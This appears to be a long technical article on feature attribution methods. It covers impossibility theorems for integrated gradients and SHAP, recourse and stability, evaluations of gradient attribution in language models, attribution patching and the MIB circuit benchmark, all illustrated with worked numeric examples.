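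Many users want to make this inference. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise her score. A developer who suspects that a network relies on hospital tags wants to know whether changing the tag on an X-ray would change the diagnosis.

### The inference as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone running a statistical test to decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases within some distance δ of its actual value. The user chooses between these two hypotheses by looking at the attributions, and can randomize the choice if necessary.

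Sensitivity and specificity measure how good the user's rule is. Sensitivity, which is unrelated here to the axiom of the same name, is the probability of answering "rises" when the output rises. Specificity is the probability of answering "falls" when it falls. The user doesn't know the model's behaviour in advance, so Bilodeau and colleagues take the lowest value of each over all models in the class.

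Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "rises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two add up to 1 for any blind guessing of this kind, so a useful rule needs a sum above 1. Under the theorem's two assumptions, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a sum above 1.

### Two models with the same attribution

Two models with a single feature are enough to show why. The baseline is 0, the input is 3, and the user asks about changes of up to 1:

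| Value of the feature | 0 (baseline) | 2 | 3 (input) | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Output of model B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Both models are straight lines between these points, and a network with one ReLU can compute either of them:

A(x) = 0.5x + 0.5·ReLU(x − 2)

B(x) = 1.5x − 2.5·ReLU(x − 2)

Near the input, A has a slope of 1 and B a slope of −1. But with only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, which is 2 for both models.

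Any rule for reading attributions answers "rises" with some probability p when the attribution is 2. The rule is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. Its lowest sensitivity is therefore at most p and its lowest specificity at most 1 − p, so they add up to at most 1. Knowing the prediction doesn't help, because both models output 2 at the input.

The same construction can combine any attribution with any local slope. For an attribution of c and a slope of s near the input, the model's slope between 0 and 2 must be (c − s)/2. With c = 2 and s = 0, the output rises to 2 and then stays flat. The feature has no effect near the input but still gets an attribution of 2, so we also can't tell from the attribution whether the feature matters locally.

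With more features, the model can be a sum of single-feature functions, one of which is A or B. By linearity, the model's attributions are the sums of the attributions for the separate functions. Completeness fixes the total attribution for each function, and integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley assign this total to the one feature the function depends on. Replacing A with B therefore changes none of the attributions.

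### The two assumptions

One assumption is that the class of models is moderately rich, meaning that a model's behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour elsewhere. Piecewise-linear functions, which ReLU networks can compute, are rich enough, but linear models are not. If the user knows that the model is linear, dividing a feature's attribution by its change from the baseline gives the slope exactly.

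The other assumption is that the baseline lies outside the region the user asks about. With a baseline of 2.5 instead of 0, the attributions would be 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the sign would give the right answer for both. In practice, baselines are usually far from the input, as a black image is from a photograph. The theorem still applies to a method that averages over many baselines if some of them lie outside the region, because the model's behavior there can still offset its behavior near the input.

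### Why the gradient can succeed

The plain gradient is linear but not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. At the input 3, the gradient is 1 for A and −1 for B, which gives the user the correct answer. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient succeeds in general if the changes are small enough.

How small the change in the feature has to be depends on how quickly the slope changes. Suppose the slope at the input is 1 and changes by at most 2 per unit of the feature. Raising the feature by h then raises the output by at least h − h², which is positive for every h between 0 and 1. If the slope can change by 200 per unit, the output is guaranteed to rise only when h is below 0.01. A user who has only the gradient doesn't know which case applies.

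The gradient of a saturated function is zero, which is the right answer to this question because small changes to the feature have no effect on the output. Earlier sections counted the zero gradient as a defect.

### Experiments on trained networks

Training might never produce models as awkward as A and B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on tabular data and on images. They used these networks to compare attribution methods on two tasks. The first was recourse, which means finding out how to change a feature to get a better outcome, and the second was detecting spurious features.

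Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

The results suggest that the theorem's relevance isn't limited to rare, artificial functions. They also limit the case for using the gradient. An image network's gradient often varies sharply between neighbouring inputs, so it may be reliable only for input changes too small to be of interest. This may explain the gradient's poor results on images, although the experiments don't isolate the cause.

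### Querying the model directly

A user who has defined the question precisely can answer it by changing the feature and running the model again, without using attributions. For A and B, the outputs at 2, 3 and 4 suggest the answer. More queries between these points reduce the risk of missing a rise or fall.

When several features can change together, the number of combinations to query grows exponentially with the number of features. Testing ten values of one feature takes ten evaluations, but testing every combination of ten values for each of six features takes a million. Querying is therefore more practical for an applicant who can change her income and debt than for a developer who wants to know about every pixel.

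### Local change and credit relative to a baseline

The theorem rules out a worst-case guarantee, so a user who knows more about the model can do better. For example, if the output never changes direction as the feature rises, the model can't be B, and a positive attribution at 3 with a baseline of 0 means that the output rises. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) similarly argues that the impossibility results from overly general assumptions. Bilodeau and colleagues also have a result for the average over models, but that average depends on how likely each model is. If A and B are equally likely at first, they are still equally likely after the user sees an attribution of 2.

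Another objection is that integrated gradients and SHAP were never meant to predict the effect of small changes. In both A and B, the feature accounts for the whole rise in the output from 0 to 2, so an attribution of 2 correctly measures its contribution relative to the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many known failures of attribution methods to the methods' assumptions and argue that the results are meaningful only relative to those assumptions.

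This objection supports the methods but not the common way of reading them. Like the investor in the first section who has a dollar to invest, the applicant who asks what to change needs the coefficients, not the past contributions. No single set of numbers can always serve both purposes. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* shows this with a local version of the dummy axiom, which requires a feature to get zero whenever the output doesn't depend on it near the input. In the model that climbs to 2 and stays flat, this axiom requires the feature to get zero, but completeness requires it to get 2.

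Even the sign of a Shapley value can depend on other people's records when the method averages over the data. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers the model x₁ − x₂² and a person with x₁ = 16 and x₂ = 4. The features are independent, so the Shapley value of x₂ is the average of x₂² in the data minus this person's x₂², which is 16. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5, the average is 13 and the Shapley value is −3. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is 12. In both cases the slope at x₂ = 4 is −8, so a slightly higher x₂ would lower this person's score.

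### Completeness and the local linear model

Srinivas and Fleuret had found a related conflict in 2019, in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes one linear function in each. They call a method weakly dependent on the input if its attributions are the same at every point of a region, as the plain gradient's are. They proved that no saliency map can always be both weakly dependent and complete, even if completeness requires only that the output can be calculated from the map and the input. This is because a linear function of D features has D weights and a bias, but the map has only D numbers.

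Their example computes x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives these attributions at three points of the second region:

| Input | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The ranking reverses although the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at all three points. In the published example, the output is zero when only one input is above 1, so it jumps in a way that a ReLU network's output can't. The jumps are not essential, because the continuous function

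x₁ + 3x₂ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1)

has the same values in both regions and the same attributions. Srinivas and Fleuret call these attributions counter-intuitive, but they follow from the comparison with zero. The first unit of x₂ added 3 to the output and the first unit of x₁ added only 1, and at (1.5, 1.5) this difference still outweighs what came later.

Their solution is to credit the network's biases as well as its inputs. In a ReLU network, the output equals the sum of all inputs and biases, each multiplied by its gradient. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the input gets 0 and the bias outside the ReLU gets 1. This satisfies both properties, but learning that a bias term was responsible doesn't help a loan applicant much.

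### Useful directions and stable attributions

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved that for some continuous models, no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. They read an attribution as a direction in which to move the features. A method is recourse sensitive if this direction leads to a sufficient improvement within the user's reach whenever there is one. The gradient guarantees neither recourse sensitivity nor continuity. For the models in the theorem, any recourse-sensitive method can give similar users very different advice.

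The function x² is enough for the proof. Suppose a user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2. Only moving left works below −0.75, only moving right works above 0.75, and both work in between. The attribution must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it is continuous, it must be zero at some point in between, where it gives the user no direction even though either would work.

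Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that checks portrait photographs. It computes the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and of the background, and rejects the picture if the result is too small. On one rejected picture, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all gave every pixel zero, as happens when the two averages are equal. Yet darkening the background would have got the picture accepted. LIME, with the person and the background marked by hand, gave every pixel a large positive value, but brightening every pixel equally doesn't change the contrast.

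Their counterexample for integrated gradients depends partly on how the attribution is read. The function is exp(−x²) with a baseline of 0, and the user wants to lower the output. The attribution is exp(−x²) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0, so Fokkema and colleagues read it as advice to move left. For a user at x = 2 who can move by 1, this raises the output. But dividing the attribution by the change from the baseline gives the average slope, about −0.49, which correctly suggests moving right. At x = 0 the method fails under either reading, because it gives the user no direction.

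Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity before recourse, since recourse is the purpose of such an explanation. They also suggest reporting several directions when more than one works. Some simple models allow both recourse and continuity. For example, if the accepted inputs form a convex region, the direction to the nearest accepted input provides recourse and changes continuously with the input.

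Stability is also a problem when developers retrain a model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair of features) at once. If two features are nearly copies of each other, one accurate model may rely mainly on the first and another on the second. A ranking that orders the two faithfully then has to differ between the models, so it can't be stable. The proof has passed a computer check in the proof language Lean. The result limits claims about which features matter in the data, but is less of a problem for a user who wants to explain one particular model.

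### Exact Shapley values and decisive features

Huang and Marques-Silva criticise Shapley values on other grounds in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). Earlier critics had mostly examined tools that approximate Shapley values, as Marques-Silva and Huang point out in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), so the problems they found might have come from the approximation. The newer criticism concerns the exact values and judges them by a standard from logic, under which a feature is relevant if it belongs to a smallest set of features whose values guarantee the prediction.

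A model with two yes-or-no features shows how the two standards can conflict. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is 4 if x₂ = 0 and 0 if x₂ = 1. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the prediction of 1, and x₂ is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally common and absent features take average values, the Shapley calculation is:

| Order | Average output at each step | Added by x₁ | Added by x₂ |
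|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1.5, 1, 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Average | | 0 | −0.5 |

The irrelevant feature gets all the credit and the decisive one gets none. Correlation between features can lead Conditional Shapley to credit a feature that the model never uses, but here the features are independent, and the model does use x₂ when x₁ = 0.

The arithmetic correctly describes how the average output changes as the features become known. It misleads only someone who wants to know which features guarantee the prediction. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) accepts that irrelevant features can outrank the most influential ones, but argues that the problem comes from the game rather than the Shapley value, and that a different game can remove it. In the example, let the payoff be the probability that the prediction stays at 1. It is 0.5 with no features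 known, 1 whenever x₁ is known and 0.5 with only x₂ known. The Shapley values are then 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

### How far a local explanation reaches

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to gradients, but a limit that Han and colleagues proved in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) does. This limit concerns explanations that approximate a model with a simpler one, such as a straight line. If no simple model fits everywhere, any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood of the input has a large error in some other neighbourhood. That error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any simple model could achieve over all inputs.

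The line x − 1, for example, matches Model A exactly between 2 and 4, but at the baseline it gives −1 instead of 0, an error of 1. The best line for the whole range from 0 to 4 is 0.75x − 0.25, whose error never exceeds 0.25. The theorem doesn't favour either line, so a user has to decide which range of inputs matters before choosing an explanation.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend the criticism to gradients. They ask what an explanation adds for someone who already knows the prediction and the general class of the model. The explanation rules out every function that would have led to a different explanation. They call it informative only if the remaining functions form a less complex set than before, measured by how well they can fit random labels.

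By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general, and the gradient is uninformative for differentiable functions in general. A differentiable function can have a given value and slope at the input and change slope immediately away from it, so the gradient places almost no limit on what the function does elsewhere. This is consistent with the favourable result of Bilodeau and colleagues, because the gradient still gives the exact slope at the input. But without further information, the user can't tell how far from the input to rely on it.

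Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations in their current form are unlikely to satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation. This conclusion depends partly on what the article requires, which lawyers still dispute. SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees, and the gradient becomes informative when the model's slopes and curvature are small. A developer could therefore publish limits on the tree depth, or on the slopes and curvature, along with the explanation, or guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a stated region around the input.

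## Gradient attribution in language models, 2023 to 2026

A language model converts each token, a word or part of a word, into a vector called an embedding. Unlike the token, the embedding can change by a small amount, so gradient methods attribute the output to the embedding's entries. Researchers also apply these methods to the activations of single components inside the model. They can check one of these attributions by replacing the activation and running the model again.

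### One score per token

Kokhlikyan and colleagues score each token by the sum of its entries' attributions, which preserves completeness. Another possible score is the length of the vector of attributions, in which opposite signs don't cancel, so it can reverse the ranking. Two made-up tokens with two entries each show this:

| Token | Attributions of its entries | Sum | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
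| "dull" | 0.8 and −0.7 | 0.1 | 1.06 |
| "film" | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

The length has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a token counts for or against the output, and the lengths don't add up to the change in output.

The straight path is also harder to justify for text than for images. A point halfway between a black image and a photograph is a darker photograph, but a point halfway between two embeddings usually doesn't correspond to any token. The choice of baseline is just as uncertain. The 2017 paper used all-zero vectors, while *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses the embedding of the token that marks the end of a text.

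Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) change the training instead in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns to fill in tokens hidden behind a mask, so the mask is a baseline that the model has learned to treat as a position without information. A straight path from the mask to a word would still cross points that match no token.

Finally, a generated answer has many outputs, because the model computes new probabilities for every token from the prompt and the tokens it has already written. The usual procedure attributes the log-probability of each generated token separately and adds up the results. Linearity supports this, because the token log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole answer. But the procedure then discards the attribution assigned to earlier generated tokens, which matters when the model reasons in steps.

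### Comparison with random tokens

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether the tokens with the highest attributions preserve a prediction better than random tokens do. They keep the top 20% of the tokens, remove the rest and compute how much of the score survives:

(score with the kept tokens − score with no text) / (score with the full text − score with no text)

In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment, and an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the increase over the empty text remains. They repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of words of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attribution beats, so an uninformative ranking has a win rate of about 50%.

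They removed text both by deleting tokens and by replacing them with tokens from other examples, excluding words that give away a label. The tests covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and 500 examples from each of four English datasets. Two datasets contain film reviews, short in one and long in the other. In the third, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in the fourth it sorts news by topic. They compared a gradient attribution with attention weights averaged over the whole model.

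With deletion, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of 56 settings (14 of the 28 gradient settings and 4 of the 28 attention settings). For the review with the three adjectives, one model's gradient ranked "a" first and lost to every random set.

"Worse than random" is too strong for some of the 18 results. Half of them lie between 45% and 50%, and the confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty give for similar results extend about 5 points either way. The lowest, 29.5%, is for GPT-2 on the sentence pairs. In a separate test of prompt wording, GPT-2 classified only 31% to 34% of such pairs correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among three answers. The gradient's win rate in that test ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% depending on the wording. When a model is guessing, an attribution has little to explain, so these low figures are weak evidence against the gradient.

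The gradient also produced the best result in the study, 97.2% for Llama 3.1 on the sentence pairs, and still reached 90.1% when the removed text was replaced with other tokens instead of deleted. The removal method sometimes mattered more. For Llama 3.2 on the same dataset, attention's win rate fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with replacement, while the gradient's hardly changed (83.7% and 83.4%). On long reviews, replacement usually gave higher win rates, perhaps because a long review no longer resembles a review after 80% of it is deleted.

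Random sets of the same size are a useful control because they do comparable damage to the text. The damage can still differ, since a few neighbouring words may be easier to read than the same number of scattered ones. Basu and Chakraborty also don't explain how they reduce the gradient to one number per token, and summing its components can rank the tokens differently from taking its length.

Their study provides little evidence about integrated gradients. They left it out for models with 7 billion parameters or more because it needed too much memory, and ran it only on BERT, an older and smaller model. On BERT, it significantly beat random tokens in 0% of the examples on each of the five datasets, while the plain gradient did so in 57.4% of the examples on long reviews. Their remark that integrated gradients does well on models like BERT doesn't fit these results.

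But a rate of 0% may look worse than it is. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value for one example is 1/101. If the correction for multiple testing covered the 500 examples of a dataset at the stated 10% level, no example could count as significant unless at least 50 reached this minimum. A dataset with a rate of 0% could therefore include up to 49 clear successes.

### Controlling how much text remains

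Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that another kind of test gives an unfair advantage to methods with high scores throughout. The test keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sets the embeddings of the other tokens to zero. Methods with high scores therefore keep more text, which helps to preserve the prediction. On one set of film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and DeepLIFT only 20. The random scores preserved the prediction better, with a result of 0.132 against 0.087.

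They correct this by raising all scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the text. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25 keep 39% of the tokens on average. Their square roots, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, keep 60% and rank the tokens in the same order.

They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on three classification datasets and two datasets with free answers. Here integrated gradients did run on large models, with 16 steps. Sufficiency measures how well the highly ranked tokens preserve the output, and comprehensiveness how much the output changes without them. Higher is better for both, and the averages over the five datasets were:

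| Measure | Random | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Grad-ELLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, first model | 0.427 | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0.487 |
| Sufficiency, second model | 0.365 | 0.467 | 0.458 | 0.454 |
| Comprehensiveness, first model | 0.779 | 0.878 | 0.864 | 0.919 |
| Comprehensiveness, second model | 0.499 | 0.493 | 0.499 | 0.520 |

Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. Integrated gradients beat random scores in three of the four rows and tied in the last. It had no clear advantage over gradient times input, which needs one gradient instead of 16.

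Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or whether the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order. Basu and Chakraborty kept only 20% of the text, which may have contributed to the low win rates they reported.

### Credit through the generated steps

Walker and Ewetz trace the credit that goes to earlier generated tokens back to the prompt. For each generated token, they compute an attribution over everything before it, set negative values to zero and rescale the rest to add up to 1. They then pass each generated token's credit back to its own sources until all of it reaches the prompt.

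Suppose a prompt consists of sentences A and B, and the model writes an intermediate result C before the answer D:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution of C | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Attribution of D | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| D, with the credit of C discarded | 0 | 0.3 | – |
| D, with the credit of C passed back | 0.56 | 0.44 | – |

Sentence A gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, although the model didn't use it directly for the answer. The multiplication only roughly approximates the process. The attribution of C concerns the probability that the model writes that particular result, and a different prompt might have led it to write another one. Setting negative values to zero also removes all evidence against an output. Walker and Ewetz describe the method as a structured abstraction and don't claim that it reproduces the model's computation.

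They tested it with five attribution methods on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one dataset, they inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and counted how many of the original sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. This measure assumes that all original sentences matter about equally. On the smaller Llama model, passing credit back raised the result from 0.237 to 0.420 for a method that replaces sentences and records the change in probability. The result for integrated gradients rose less, from 0.551 to 0.635, and fell slightly on the two 8-billion-parameter models.

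In deletion tests, passing credit back improved the average score in every comparison reported for the arithmetic problems and two other datasets. Integrated gradients mostly did worse than the methods that replace text. For example, on long questions with the larger Llama model, it scored 0.412 and sentence replacement scored 0.307 (lower is better). This comparison favours sentence replacement, because the test replaces sentences with the same end-of-text tokens that the method uses to compute its scores.

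The recent evidence on integrated gradients for prompts is therefore thinner than the number of tests suggests:

| Work | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient or gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| Basu and Chakraborty | BERT only | BERT and seven larger language models |
| Huang and Chan | Llama and Mistral, 16 steps | Llama and Mistral |
| Walker and Ewetz | Four Llama and Qwen models, 20 steps | Not among the five methods |

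*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies gradient times input and occlusion to six models, but uses only seven prompts. The step counts in the table are also far below the 100 or more that earlier work on language networks used, so some of the poor results may come from a rough approximation of the integral.

### Attribution patching

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find which components of a model produce a given behaviour. These are mostly attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the layers that process each token separately. A circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out a task.

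The standard experiment is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary". The researcher then replaces one component's activation with its value on a counterfactual prompt, such as one with the names changed, and measures how much the model's preference for "Mary" drops. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) points out that each measurement requires another run of the model, which is too slow for the many connections in a large network.

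Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. If a is the activation on the original prompt, a′ the activation on the counterfactual prompt and m the measured preference, the estimated effect of replacing a with a′ is

(a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The formula multiplies the gradient by the difference from a baseline, which is the counterfactual activation. For a connection, it multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. One gradient computation covers the whole network.

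Like any single gradient, the estimate is zero where the output has saturated. For m = 1 − ReLU(1 − a), replacing a = 2 with a′ = 0 changes m by −1, but the estimate is 0. Averaging the gradient over five evenly spaced points, a = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, gives a mean gradient of 0.4 and an estimate of −0.8. More points would bring the estimate closer to −1.

With two components the average can differ from the effect of a single replacement, however many points it uses. Let m = 1 − ReLU(1 − a₁ − a₂), with both activations at 1 on the original prompt and at 0 on the counterfactual one:

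| | a₁ | a₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing one activation at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient averaged while both activations change | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The averaged gradient divides the joint effect of replacing both activations between the two components.

The averaging has two common versions. Hanna and colleagues (2024) interpolate the embeddings from the counterfactual prompt to the original one and record the gradients of all components at each step. The other version interpolates the activations, one layer at a time. With five steps and a 32-layer model, the first version needs roughly 5 runs and the second roughly 160.

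The version that takes less compute only approximates integrated gradients for the component, because evenly spaced embeddings don't produce evenly spaced activations. Suppose a = x² and m = a², and x is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Replacing a with its counterfactual value changes m by −1. The slope of m with respect to a is 2a = 2x², which averages 2/3 over evenly spaced values of x, so the estimate is −2/3. Over evenly spaced values of a, the slope averages 1, so the estimate is −1, which is exact.

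### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods by testing the circuits they find. Each method ranks all the connections in the model, and the test keeps the highest-ranked ones as the circuit, in shares from 0.1% to 100%. Everything outside the circuit takes its values from the counterfactual prompt. If the margin in favour of the right answer is 3 in the full model, 2 when only the circuit is kept, and −1 when everything is replaced, then the circuit recovers (2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 75% of the behaviour.

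The main score is the average distance from 100% over all circuit sizes, so 0 is perfect. The tasks were the sentences with two names, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. These are some of the results:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Arithmetic, Llama | Colours, Qwen | Easy science, Llama | Hard science, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
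| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Averaged over embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Averaged over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that averaging over embeddings does best overall, but its lead on this score is small. Its mean over all eleven combinations of model and task is 0.068, compared with 0.075 for plain attribution patching and 0.095 for averaging over activations. Without the names task on Qwen, plain attribution patching would be slightly ahead.

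Averaging over embeddings has a much clearer lead over plain attribution patching on the benchmark's other score, which is higher for circuits that favour the right answer. It beat plain attribution patching in all eleven combinations, with a mean of 1.56 against 0.93, according to figures published later in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). When Mueller and colleagues ranked whole components instead of connections, averaging also improved the main score in ten of eleven combinations, though these circuits did worse than those made of connections.

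Exact activation patching did best on GPT-2 but badly on Qwen. On a small model built with a known circuit, it identified the right connections less well than a random ranking did. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it takes so much computation, which may partly explain the poor results. They also point out that it measures one connection at a time, while the test replaces many together. The example with two components shows how measuring connections separately can miss those that matter jointly.

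The benchmark has an advantage over most deletion tests because the model produces each replacement activation on some prompt. Combining activations from two prompts may still be unnatural, and the result depends on which counterfactual prompt is used. For example, if the counterfactual prompt swaps one name for a random name, the circuit only has to distinguish the right name from a random one.

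### Later results and corrections

Arad and colleagues report a later round of the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods. One team averaged the scores from plain attribution patching, both integrated versions and a method that learns which connections to remove. This average scored best for favouring the right answer in all three combinations of task and model that the team entered. On the names task with GPT-2, it scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for averaging over embeddings.

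Another team noticed that a connection's score can be positive on some prompts and negative on others. The team recomputed the scores on resampled prompts and dropped connections whose sign was unstable. This gave distances of 0.01 to 0.04 on the names task. For Llama on the colour questions, the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for averaging over embeddings.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) attributes some errors to the way attention works. An attention head forms a weighted average of values from different tokens. The weights add up to 1, so if one token loses weight, the others gain it. Suppose three tokens have attention scores of 5, 5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The output is 0.997, and its gradient with respect to either of the first two scores is about 0.002. Removing one of the first two tokens lowers the output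 only to 0.993, but removing both lowers it to 0. The paper changes the gradient rule for attention to approximate the effect of changing several scores together, and reports the best results on the benchmark up to that time.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the slope changes. For m = a², with a going from 3 to 0, the gradient alone predicts a change of −18. The second-order term adds 9, which gives the true change of −9. But in a completely flat region the second derivative is also zero, so a correction computed at the original activation can't fix saturation there.

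According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), researchers often rank connections by attribution, then confirm the important ones by intervention. They also have to choose what to measure. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate. It checks that its measure follows this behaviour before looking for the circuit.

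### Is completeness worth having inside a model?

*Interpretability*, a forum post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a theoretical case for using integrated gradients on internal activations. Apollo Research wanted to measure how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact. The post starts from implementation invariance, completeness, the dummy axiom and linearity. Because the axes of a hidden layer are often arbitrary, a useful attribution shouldn't depend on them. The post therefore adds the requirement that if one axis points along the activation vector, that axis should get all the credit.

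For an activation of (3, 4) and a baseline of zero, let u be the coordinate along the activation vector and w the coordinate at right angles to it. The activation is u = 5 and w = 0. On the straight line from the baseline to the activation, w stays at zero, so its attribution is zero. A path that raises the first original coordinate and then the second passes through u = 1.8 and w = −2.4. For the output u·w, which is zero at both ends, this path attributes −6 to u and 6 to w.

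The post's conclusion that only integrated gradients meets all five requirements needs stronger assumptions. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the four starting axioms single out averages of monotone paths only if non-decreasing positivity is also assumed. The coordinate requirement, too, excludes Baseline Shapley only if the path through the layer must stay the same when the axes change. Recomputing Baseline Shapley with u and w as the features also gives zero for w, because w equals its baseline value.

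Apollo Research leaves the choice of baseline open. Zero isn't obviously neutral, and the average activations of one layer don't produce the average activations of the next. If a ReLU's input is −1 half the time and 1 the other half, its average input is 0, which gives an output of 0, but its average output is 0.5.

A commenter also objected that integrated gradients takes several runs, while replacing an activation takes one. The reply was that integrated gradients takes less computation for all pairs of features in two layers if each pair needs its own replacement run. With 1,000 features per layer and 20 steps, it takes 20,000 gradient computations instead of a million runs. But if a researcher only wants to see how the next layer changes, one replacement shows the effect on all of that layer's features, so 1,000 runs are enough.

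The main objection in the comments was to completeness. One commenter saw no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline and argued that researchers should give up completeness because no sensible method satisfies it. The reply was that scores without some fixed total can hardly be called attributions, and that the objection would also apply to Shapley values.

The benchmark gives the commenter some support. Averaging over embeddings had the best overall results, although its component scores needn't add up to the change in output. A circuit search only needs to rank the components well. But averaging over activations, which is closer to integrated gradients, did best on the small model with the known circuit, so the benchmark doesn't settle the dispute.
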